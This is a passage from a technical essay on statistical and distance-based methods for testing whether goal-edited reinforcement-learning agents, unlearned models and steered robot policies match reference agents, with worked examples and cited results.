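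There is a limit to how much can go wrong this way, though it is a loose one. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2017 paper on safe reinforcement learning, bounds the gap between two policies' state occupancies by their average action divergence:

Σ_s ∣μ_π′(*s*) − μ_π(*s*)∣ ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) · E_{s∼μ_π}[TV(π′(· | *s*), π(· | *s*))]

where TV is total variation. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 198. An average total variation of only 0.01 therefore allows a gap of up to 1.98, when the largest possible gap is 2. Most small differences don't compound like this, but the testers can't assume so without looking at where the agents go.

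When a language model writes one answer and stops, Laidlaw and colleagues treat the whole answer as a single action, so the two kinds of distance are equal. They expected the distances to differ once developers trained models over long conversations or with tools.

Occupancy measures also have weaknesses. Two guards who walk the same circuit in opposite directions spend equal time in every room, so the distance between their state occupancies is zero. Their state-action occupancies differ, because they leave each room by different doors. Occupancies are also hard to estimate, since all but the smallest environments have too many states to list. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two agents' state-action pairs apart, and computed the divergence from its outputs. Ke and colleagues also use a discriminator, and show that in theory their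 estimate is a lower bound on the true divergence. A small value may therefore mean that the agents behave alike, or that the discriminator was too weak to tell them apart. Before reporting a match, testers should check that their discriminator can separate the reference from the unedited agent.

Measuring how far an edit has moved an agent from where it started requires no reference agent, but this distance can fail to separate the change the designers wanted from one they didn't. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares a frozen safe agent with an agent that exploited a flaw in the reward and an agent trained on the true reward, in each of four small grid worlds. It tests whether any penalty on occupancy distance from the safe agent would favour the agent trained on the true reward. When the agents chose their actions by a softmax rule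 and the penalty used the square root of χ², some penalty worked for every seed in one grid world and for no seed in the other three. With a mostly greedy rule, some penalty worked for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four grid worlds.

### The score on the target objective

Once the testers know how often an agent does each thing, they can work out its *return*, the reward it collects. In Laidlaw and colleagues' notation,

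*J*(π, *R*) = Σ μ_π(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*)

Two agents with the same state-action occupancy earn the same return under every reward function. If the total variation distance between their occupancies is 0.1 and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, their returns can differ by at most 0.1. However, agents that earn the same return under one reward function can have quite different occupancies.

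The *performance difference lemma* connects the return gap to individual decisions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). It uses two quantities. *V*(*s*) is the return that the reference agent can expect from state *s* onward. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return it can expect if it first takes action *a* and then carries on as usual. Their difference *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) is the *advantage* of the action. If *J* is the total discounted reward of an episode, without the factor 1 − γ, the lemma is

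*J*(π_edited) − *J*(π_reference) = E_edited [ Σ_t γ^*t* *A*(*s_t*, *a_t*) ]

The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) takes only a few lines. On average, each advantage equals the immediate reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Adding these terms along an episode cancels the value of every state after the first, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the edited agent's total reward minus the reference agent's value at the start.

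Suppose that at the original junction, turning right leads to a blue box worth 10 and turning left leads to a dead end worth 0. The reference agent turns right with probability 0.95, so its value there is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Turning right therefore has an advantage of 0.5, and turning left has an advantage of −9.5. The edited agent turns right with probability 0.80, so its average advantage is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.20 × (−9.5) = −1.5, which matches the gap between its expected return of 8 and the reference agent's 9.5. If both corridors instead led to the blue box in the same number of steps, neither action would be better than the other, so both advantages and the return gap would be zero, even though the total variation between the agents would still be 0.15.

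To use the lemma, the testers need estimates of the reference agent's values. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a second network to predict them. Without one, the testers can estimate the values by running the reference agent onward from each state. The breakdown by decision is useful because errors can cancel out in a single average. For example, an edited agent might beat its reference in half the mazes and lose to it by the same amount in the others.

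### Different routes, same goal

An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. Reaching the top-right corner earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. One optimal agent goes right, right, up, up, and another goes up, up, right, right. Both have the same goal by any ordinary standard, and each finishes with 6 points.

| What the testers compare | Total variation between the two agents |
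|---|---|
| First action | 1 |
| Whole trajectory | 1 |
| Action taken in each square (state-action occupancy) | 1 |
| Squares visited (state occupancy) | 0.6 |
| Final square | 0 |

The 0.6 arises because each agent visits five squares and the two share only the first and the last. The values cannot rise from the whole trajectory down to the squares visited, because each row discards information that the row above it contains. Ke and colleagues prove part of this, showing that the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between average state-action distributions. The value for the final square can be higher than the value for squares visited. For example, two agents that share their first four squares and end in different ones are 0.2 apart in squares visited but 1 apart in final square.

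An edited agent could therefore have the right goal and still be at the maximum total variation distance from its reference. If two reference agents, trained with different seeds, learned the two routes, the edited agent's score would depend on which of them the testers used. Comparing final squares or returns avoids this problem, but it requires the testers to decide that the route doesn't matter. That decision would be wrong if the developers wanted the agent to stay off the left-hand column.

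It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that two agents have the same goal because the distance between them is zero. In the mazes where Mini and colleagues' agent learned to find cheese, the cheese always lay within the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In an easy maze where the only path to the top-right corner runs through the cheese, an agent that seeks the cheese and an agent that seeks the corner take the same steps, visit the same squares and earn the same return. Every distance described so far is therefore zero. If we move the cheese down a side passage, the cheese-seeking agent scores 10 and the corner-seeking agent scores 0. No formula could have detected this difference in the easy maze, because the agents behave identically there.

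### Comparing objectives directly

The testers might instead use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to estimate which reward function the edited agent seems to pursue, and then compare it with the target objective. This seems closer to measuring goals, but reward functions are harder to compare than they appear.

Two reward functions can give different numbers everywhere and still call for the same behaviour. The standard example is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ as follows:

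*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the number of steps to the blue box. The agent gets an extra point for each step toward the box and loses a point for each step away. If it starts four steps away, it collects four extra points by the time it arrives, whichever route it takes, because it regains any points it loses on a detour. The optimal routes therefore stay the same, as they also do if every reward is multiplied by 2. A useful distance between reward functions must be zero when they differ only in these ways. Mathematicians call a distance that can be zero between two different things a *pseudometric*, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that comparisons of rewards need one for this reason.

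Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC. It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes the shaping:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]

where *S*, *A* and *S*′ are states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping changes the average rewards by just enough to cancel its effect on *R*. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones.

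Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a 3-by-3 grid. When every move works as intended, both have the same optimal policy, so someone who trained an agent on each and watched them might conclude that the rewards were equivalent. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters if the agent sometimes slips, because the best policy under Cliff is then to walk along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a penalty of 4 for falling off the cliff.

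A small EPIC distance over a broad enough set of transitions also guarantees that the best policy for one reward function loses little when scored by the other. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that this guarantee is too weak, partly because it covers only optimal policies. Their own family of distances, also called STARC, additionally ignores how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. It gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst possible loss. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. However, STARC depends on the environment, whereas EPIC applies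 to every building with the same states and actions.

Estimation is again a problem. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is zero, but they estimated about 0.90. Their estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, and all the rewards they tried ranked in the expected order. They attribute the overestimate to summing absolute values, which turns all noise into added distance. Such an estimate can show which of two edits came closer to the target, but comparing it with a fixed margin would be a mistake.

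The larger difficulty is the earlier step of inferring a reward from what an agent does. Gleave and colleagues give a simple case with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, so its behaviour doesn't reveal its preference between B and C. If the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

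In maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, policies that behaved much like the expert came with badly wrong estimates of the objective. The experiments used two versions of an inverse reinforcement learning method that trains a policy and a reward function together from an expert's demonstrations. The policies had average returns of −5.43 and −5.05, against −5.19 for agents trained on the true reward. But the inferred reward functions were at EPIC distances of about 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one, and new agents trained on them had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

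A distance between inferred rewards is much weaker evidence for judging an edit than it sounds. These distances are more useful before the test, while the developers are still writing the target objective. For example, the developers could compute the EPIC distance between a reward that gives red objects zero points and one that gives them minus one. If the distance is large, the choice deserves some thought before they train reference agents.

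### Which situations to average over

Every distance here except the single-state measures is an average, and the testers must choose what to average over. Suppose a building has a junction and two wings. The right wing contains only a blue box, while the left wing contains a blue box and a red box in opposite corners. An episode lasts ten steps, one at the junction and nine in whichever wing the agent enters. As before, the reference agent turns right with probability 0.95 and the edited agent with probability 0.80. In the right wing, the two agents always choose the same action. In the left wing, the reference agent heads for the blue box and the edited agent for the red one, so their actions always differ.

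| Situations included | Average total variation |
|---|---|
| States the reference agent visits | 0.06 |
| States the edited agent visits | 0.195 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.13 |
| Left wing only, where the old and new goals conflict | 1 |

The policies are the same in every row. The edit looks successful on the reference agent's episodes because the reference agent rarely enters the wing where the edited agent goes wrong. This is a well-known problem in imitation learning. An agent trained only on situations an expert visits can make a small mistake and end up in a situation it wasn't trained for. One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, which takes a lot of time if the expert is a person. Here both agents are networks, so the testers can easily query either one in any situation, and they shouldn't rely on the reference agent's episodes alone.

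Using only the edited agent's episodes also has a drawback, because the edited agent may reach states that the reference agent never encountered in training, where the reference agent's choices may be arbitrary. A mixture of both agents' episodes is a reasonable default, but as the table shows, it can dilute a serious disagreement until it looks minor.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to demonstrate a similar weakness. It matches the true reward everywhere in their maze except near one distant spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 over the transitions in an expert's runs, 0.017 over random wandering, and 0.397 over a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the largest distance because its runs often got round the wall and then strayed from the direct path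 to the goal. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the inferred rewards. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a broad range of plausible transitions while leaving out impossible ones, such as jumping through walls.

A claim about goals is best tested in situations where the old and new goals require different actions. Mini and colleagues use the term *decision square* for the point in a maze where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, an unedited agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. A tester who had tried only mazes with the cheese close by might have concluded that the agent's only goal was to reach it. Situations where the goals conflict therefore also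 need to vary in layout and distance.

They also depend on which rival goals the developers have thought of, including near misses such as "not red". And because conflicts can be rare in ordinary use, an average over them alone may overstate how often the edited agent would go wrong. The best practice is to report the distance separately for ordinary episodes and for conflict situations, using at least one measure of actions and one of outcomes, because each misses something:

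| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation in one state | Any difference in action probabilities, on a fixed scale | Where the actions lead |
| KL(reference ‖ edited) in one state | Actions that the edited agent has nearly stopped taking | Most new actions that the reference agent never takes |
| Divergence between whole trajectories | Small differences that add up over an episode | Whether a different route serves the same goal |
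| Distance between state occupancies | Time spent in different places | The order of visits and the actions taken there |
| Difference in return | Mistakes that cost reward under the target objective | Different goals that earn the same score in the test situations |
| EPIC or STARC distance between inferred rewards | Objectives that would separate in new situations | Errors in inferring the rewards, and anything outside the sampled transitions |

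## Deciding whether the difference is small enough

The total variation distance between the edited agent and its reference was 0.15 at the junction in the last section. To judge that number, the testers need the unedited agent's distance from the reference as a baseline, and the distance between reference agents trained with different seeds. If two such reference agents typically differ by 0.15, the edited agent matches the reference about as well as another retrained agent would.

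### Two anchors

The distance from the unedited agent to the reference gives a simple *recovery score*:

1 − *D*(π_edited, π_reference) / *D*(π_unedited, π_reference)

The score is 1 if the edited agent matches the reference exactly, 0 if the edit left it equally far away, and negative if the edit moved it further away. At the junction, the unedited agent was 0.90 from the reference and the edited agent was 0.15 from it, so the score is 1 − 0.15/0.90 ≈ 0.83.

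A score of 1 is too much to ask, because a second reference agent with a different seed wouldn't reach it either. Suppose the testers train several reference agents, average over many junctions, and again get 0.15 and 0.90. The reference agents differ from one another by 0.12 on average. This *seed spread* is the distance that ordinary retraining leaves, and the corrected score takes it into account:

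[*D*(π_unedited, π_reference) − *D*(π_edited, π_reference)] / [*D*(π_unedited, π_reference) − *D*(π_reference, π_reference′)]

Here π_reference′ is a reference agent with another seed. The result is 0.75/0.78, or about 0.96.

Like the raw distances, both scores depend on the measure. At the original junction, the uncorrected score is 0.83 by total variation, 0.96 by KL and 0.99 by χ². The corrected score can also exceed 1, because an edited agent can be closer to each reference agent than the reference agents are to each other. This happens if two reference agents turn right with probabilities 0.83 and 0.95 and the edited agent does so with probability 0.89. The correction becomes unreliable when the seed spread is nearly as large as the unedited agent's distance. With an unedited distance of 0.90, an edited distance of 0.82 and a seed spread of 0.80, the corrected score is 0.80, but it drops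 to 0.53 if the true spread is 0.75. Testers should always publish the three distances next to the score.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, measured both anchors for image generators that were supposed to forget a painter's style. Their distance is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. For Monet, two models retrained without the style were only 0.27 apart, and the unedited model was 84.4 from its retrained reference. After two unlearning methods, ESD and EDiff, the distances were 180.9 and 334.7, which give corrected scores of about −1.1 and −3.0. A classifier that only checked whether the pictures still looked like Monet's had rated the two methods 100% and 99% successful. The retrained models responded to the unfamiliar name by painting in some other recognizable style, while the edited ones produced pictures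 with hardly any style. The distances are approximate, because finding the exact likelihood of an image takes too much computation for these models, but the edited models are so far outside the seed spread that the conclusion looks safe.

Known cases can also show whether a measure works. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 language models on material that a model might later have to forget, and 30 models without it. They then checked how reliably each metric gave higher scores to the models that had the knowledge. ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces, scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Testers could check a discriminator, or any measure of distance between policies, in the same way, using several agents trained to find red boxes and several trained to find blue ones.

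### Why finding no difference proves little

An ordinary significance test assumes that two things are the same and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one may mean either that there is no difference or that the testers collected too little data to detect it.

The TOFU benchmark uses a large p-value as its measure of success. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned language models on all 200, then applied unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, giving forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 questions. The reference was a single model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. For each forgotten question, they computed a "truth ratio", which is the model's average probability for several wrong answers divided by its probability for a paraphrase of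 the right one, adjusted for length.

They compared the two models' truth ratios with a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. It takes the share of questions on which each model's ratio falls below some value, and finds the value at which these two shares differ most. Call that largest gap *G*. With *n* questions per model, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

*p* ≈ 2 exp(−*nG*²)

Maini and colleagues call this p-value the "forget quality", and higher is better. But *n* is in the exponent, so the score depends heavily on the number of questions:

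| Questions in the forget set | p-value if the gap is 0.2 | Largest gap that still passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A model with a gap of 0.2 looks like a success with 40 questions and a clear failure with 400, so anyone could get a better score by asking fewer questions.

Even with only 40 questions, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05. The values for Llama-2-7B never exceeded 0.01, which by the same approximation means gaps of at least 0.36. On larger forget sets, some models did score well, but they had become unusable. Maini and colleagues point out that a model producing gibberish can get a high forget quality because it gives similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so they report a separate score for usefulness. Failing this test is good evidence of a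 difference, since the test found one even with little data, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the models are similar.

Cho and colleagues describe another way to misread the score, which is to treat a rising p-value as a measure of how much a model has forgotten. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B to remove two of the invented authors, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but the model still recited some of the answers it was supposed to forget word for word. Its probabilities for the paraphrases had moved toward the retrained model's, while the original wording was still very likely. The test still correctly failed the model, because 10⁻⁵ is well below the usual threshold. By their own distance measure, none of the five methods they tested came near the seed spread.

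*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) still uses the score, treating a higher p-value as better forgetting. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) found the score "highly sensitive" and moved it to an appendix.

### Testing for a match

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large, and the testers have to collect enough evidence to reject that. For a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as the difference Δ between two agents' returns, *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) writes the two hypotheses as

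*H*₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against *H*₁: |Δ| < δ

where δ is the equivalence margin, fixed in advance. The standard procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against Δ ≤ −δ and the other against Δ ≥ δ, and needs both to succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −δ and δ. A distance between policies can't be negative, so only the upper side matters. The testers need a 95% upper confidence limit on *D* that is below ε.

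Suppose they set ε at 0.20. They edit six separately trained agents and pair each with its own reference agent. The six distances average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, the upper limit is

0.15 + 2.015 × 0.04/√6 ≈ 0.183

where 2.015 comes from the *t* distribution for six observations. The edit passes. With only three pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the upper limit would be 0.217 and the edit would fail. A small sample makes it harder to pass this test, whereas it makes a high forget quality easier to get.

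Two models can differ detectably and still count as equivalent. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of two audio models on a five-point scale. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This interval excludes zero, so an ordinary test at the 10% level would find a difference. But it lies within the chosen margin of ±0.25, so the models count as equivalent. They would have failed the equivalence test with a margin of ±0.2.

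The choice of margin therefore matters a great deal, and it can't be derived mathematically. Yoon and colleagues' definition of approximate unlearning likewise leaves the tolerance τ open. For returns, the developers can usually decide from the consequences. If losing half a point out of 10 is acceptable, the margin is 0.5. It's much harder to judge whether a total variation of 0.2 is acceptable, so a reference value helps. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compared two kinds of probe across ten models, set its margin at 0.03, twice a tolerance of 0.015 that it had measured.

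Testers could similarly base the margin on the seed spread. Doubling a spread of 0.12 would give a margin of 0.24. But a more erratic training algorithm widens the spread, which makes it easier for an edit to pass. Testers can use the unedited agent's distance to cap the margin. For example, they might also require a recovery score of at least 0.8. If the unedited agent's distance is 0.90, the edited agent's distance can then be at most 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18. The six pairs above would narrowly fail this requirement because their upper limit is 0.183.

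The margin also has to be smaller than the difference that a rival explanation predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points and acknowledges that this equalled the threshold for an effect predicted by a competing hypothesis. Passing the test was therefore compatible with an effect of that size. Similarly, a margin of 0.20 can't rule out that the edit merely made the agent more likely to go left, if such an agent would differ from the reference by 0.15 in the test buildings.

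Reasonable people will choose different margins, so it helps to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and repeated its tests at 3 and 7. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* recommends publishing the confidence interval with the margin, which lets readers apply their own.

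### The cost in seeds

These calculations depend on what counts as one observation. Running an edited agent for another thousand episodes gives a more precise estimate of its distance from its reference, but provides no information about other seeds. *The Deterministic Horizon* bases one equivalence claim on three runs per condition, and cautions that the runs differed only because of server nondeterminism. Close agreement among three such runs does not show that an independent repetition would agree too.

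Suppose the developers have edited one agent and trained *n* reference agents. A simple test is to compute each agent's average distance to all the others and rank the *n* + 1 agents. If the edited agent were just another agent trained on the target objective, it would be as likely as any other to rank as the most unusual. The chance of this is 1/(*n* + 1), so the p-value can't be smaller than that:

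| Reference agents | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

With five reference agents, no edited agent could differ significantly from them at the 0.05 level, so even the unedited agent would pass. With 19, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and the test reaches it only if the edited agent is the most unusual of the 20.

The same arithmetic limits how confidently developers can claim a match. Suppose the edited agent is within ε of all *n* reference agents. If the developers trained one more, the chance that it would be further from the edited agent than all the others is at most 1/(*n* + 1). With five reference agents, they can therefore claim with only 83% confidence that the next one would also be within ε, and they need 19 to claim it with 95% confidence. Unlike the calculation with the *t* distribution, this doesn't assume that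 the distances are normally distributed.

Editing several independently trained agents reduces the number of training runs the test needs. If the developers edit four agents and compare them with four references trained from scratch, the eight agents can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the edited and reference groups are further apart than the groups in any other division, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. This takes eight training runs, four for the original agents and four for the references, while testing one edited agent against 19 references takes 20. If the references are instead fine-tuned from the same four original agents, the two groups aren't independent, and the testers should compare each edited agent with the reference fine-tuned from the same original.

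Testing the edit on several agents also shows whether it works on more than one. Lanyon and colleagues found that results varied between copies of a language model too, when they ran TOFU's smallest task on five separately trained copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. For some methods, including gradient ascent, forget quality covered nearly the full possible range across the copies, so a researcher who tested only one could have reported almost any value.

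Lanyon and colleagues also derive how many times to repeat an edit on each trained network when the computing budget is fixed:

*J* = √[(σ²_unlearn/σ²_train) × (*c*_train/*c*_unlearn)], rounded up

The values of *c* are the computation needed to train one network and to edit and evaluate it once. In the earlier example, the variances were 4 for unlearning and 16 for training. If training takes 100 times as much computation as an edit, then *J* = √(0.25 × 100) = 5. With enough computation for 1,050 edits, the developers could train ten agents and edit each five times, which gives a variance of 1.68.

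Training so many networks can take too much compute when the models are large and trained from scratch. Maini and colleagues used one reference model for this reason, and rejected an approach from a 2023 unlearning competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies. Compute is less of a concern for small agents or short fine-tuning runs. Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to fine-tune each copy of their model.

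### Averages that hide failures

An average can make a serious disagreement look small, as in the example of the building with two wings, and recovery scores and equivalence tests don't prevent this. Suppose 95% of the test buildings contain only a blue box, which the unedited agent tends to ignore, and the other 5% contain a red box as well. The edited agent collects the blue box when that's the only box, but reverts to collecting the red one when it sees both.

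| Buildings | Share | Edited agent's distance | Unedited agent's distance | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box only | 95% | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Both boxes | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 0.064 | 0.615 | 0.90 |

The edit achieved nothing in buildings where the old and new goals conflict, even though the overall distance is well below a margin of 0.20 and the recovery score of 0.90 looks excellent. More seeds wouldn't help, because they would only make the same misleading average more precise.

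A single low score pulls a harmonic mean down much more than an ordinary mean. Maini and colleagues use a harmonic mean to combine nine measures of a model's usefulness. If eight of the nine are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31. But a harmonic mean doesn't work for recovery scores, which can be negative, and it doesn't show which measure was low. Maini and colleagues also give separate results for the forgotten authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. In one case, unlearning badly damaged a model's answers about the remaining invented authors but barely changed its answers about general facts.

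For an edited agent, the separate reports for ordinary and conflict situations should each include all three distances, the recovery score and the confidence limit. The testers can divide the situations more finely, for example into a blue box alone, both boxes at equal distances, the red box closer, and no box in sight. Each type needs its own margin, because reference agents may agree closely when a box is in view and wander differently when none is. The testers should build enough conflict situations themselves instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

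If the developers claim that the edited agent matches its references everywhere, it has to pass in every type. Testing each type at the 5% level is strict enough for this claim, because an agent that truly fails in even one type has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The 5% level would not be strict enough if the developers tested twenty types and announced only the one that passed, because chance alone could produce that pass.

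## Edited game-playing and robot agents against their references

Most studies that edit game-playing and robot agents compare the edited agent with the unedited one given a different input, which takes no extra training. A study of flying robots trained policies on the target reward, but it compared only scores, and one of those policies collided in every test episode.

### One activation in a maze network

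The maze network that Mini and colleagues edited receives a picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for standing still. Langosco and colleagues had trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with 10 points for reaching the cheese. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that tracked its position.

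To check this, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into its run on the first. The copying changed the agent's most probable action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

The effect is barely visible when averaged over the whole maze. In a related test on 30 mazes, copying changed the action probabilities by a total variation of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random location and 0.88% when it was in the same location.

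In their best-known edit, they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, a value they had chosen by hand on one maze. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path there. On 13-by-13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Their heatmaps show that moving the cheese itself to each square worked better than either edit. They concluded that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Every method worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, but the edits still made the agent more likely to go to those squares.

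The figure of 0.647 is the probability of taking the right action at a single step, not a success rate. An agent with that probability at each of ten steps would complete the path without a deviation 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. But standing still for a moment counts as a deviation, so the agent may well reach its destination much more often.

The moved cheese is an input reference because it gives the same network a new target by changing its input. The comparison shows that the edit partly reproduces the effect of moving the cheese, but not how an agent trained to reach the chosen square would behave. Such an agent would presumably walk there from anywhere in the maze, whereas the edited agent sometimes ignores its new target, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

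### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

One objection is that channel 55 encodes where the cheese is. If so, the edit gave the agent a false belief about the cheese's location, and the agent kept seeking cheese as before. The copying experiment fits this reading well, since the agent behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in the other maze.

Another of the team's edits is even easier to read as a change of belief. They built a "cheese vector" by running the network at the starting square of a maze with the cheese present and again with the cheese removed, and subtracting:

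*v* = *h*(cheese, start) − *h*(no cheese, start)

where *h* stands for the layer's activations. Subtracting *v* at every step made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. At the starting square, though, the result follows from the algebra:

*h*(cheese, start) − *v* = *h*(no cheese, start)

The later layers receive only these activations, so the edited agent's first action probabilities are exactly those of an unedited agent in a maze without cheese. After the agent moves, the match is only approximate. Mini and colleagues show two mazes in which subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese and one in which it didn't. They conclude that the edit probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the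 original maze.

Adding the cheese vector had no effect, which also favours the belief reading. If the vector set how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue it more, whereas a vector encoding the presence of cheese would only have repeated information the network already had. However, the agent's pursuit of cheese may already have been as strong as the network allowed.

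A defender of the edits could argue that a small network has no separate part for desire. Its "goal" is a set of computations that move the agent toward whatever place certain channels mark, so changing the marked place is one way to change what the agent pursues. The defender could also argue that the 11 channels may not simply be copies of one map, because each may trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

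This is a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't help much to predict what the agent will do next. If a goal is an objective that predicts behaviour in new situations, "go to where channel 55 marks cheese, unless it's too far away" predicts the edited agent better than "go to this square". Control through false beliefs also looks fragile, because the network's other ways of tracking cheese still respond to the real cheese, and a more capable agent would have more ways to notice the discrepancy.

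The team's "top-right vector" is a better candidate for a changed goal. It is the network's activations in a maze altered so that a path leads to the extreme top-right square, minus its activations in the original maze. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and subtracting it had no effect. Mini's team suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises that priority. But the two mazes differ in layout, so the vector might instead encode the belief that a path to the corner exists.

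*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* edited the plan of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing game, on levels with a short and a long solution. It added vectors to the agent's activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent toward the long one. Edits at the last of three layers made the agent solve the level the long way in 98.8% of attempts when they targeted the agent's own path, and in 80.6% when they targeted a box's path. With vectors from random probes, which control for the size of the edit, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. Success meant following a route that the researchers had specified. The corresponding reference agent would have been one trained to prefer long routes.

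### Changing the instruction inside a robot policy

For agents that follow written instructions, the input reference is more useful, because the instruction is supposed to set the goal. π0.5 is a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and an instruction. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) tried to make a simulated arm do one task while its instruction named another. In one scene, one black bowl is on a stove and another is on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction specifies which one to put on a plate.

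Their main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. At the word "stove", they set the features typical of "stove" to zero, set those typical of "wooden cabinet" to their usual values, and turned the list back into activations. The arm put the cabinet bowl on the plate in all 20 runs. With random features in place of the "wooden cabinet" ones, it never did. The unedited policy, told to fetch the cabinet bowl, also succeeded in all 20 runs.

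The result depended heavily on the settings. That edit changed 16 features per word at the first layer. With up to 64 features per word, success fell to 8 of 20. In the mirror-image scene, where the edit had to send the arm from the cabinet to the stove, success was 8 of 20 with 16 features and 20 of 20 with the larger set. Reporting only the better setting for each scene would overstate how well the method would do in a new one.

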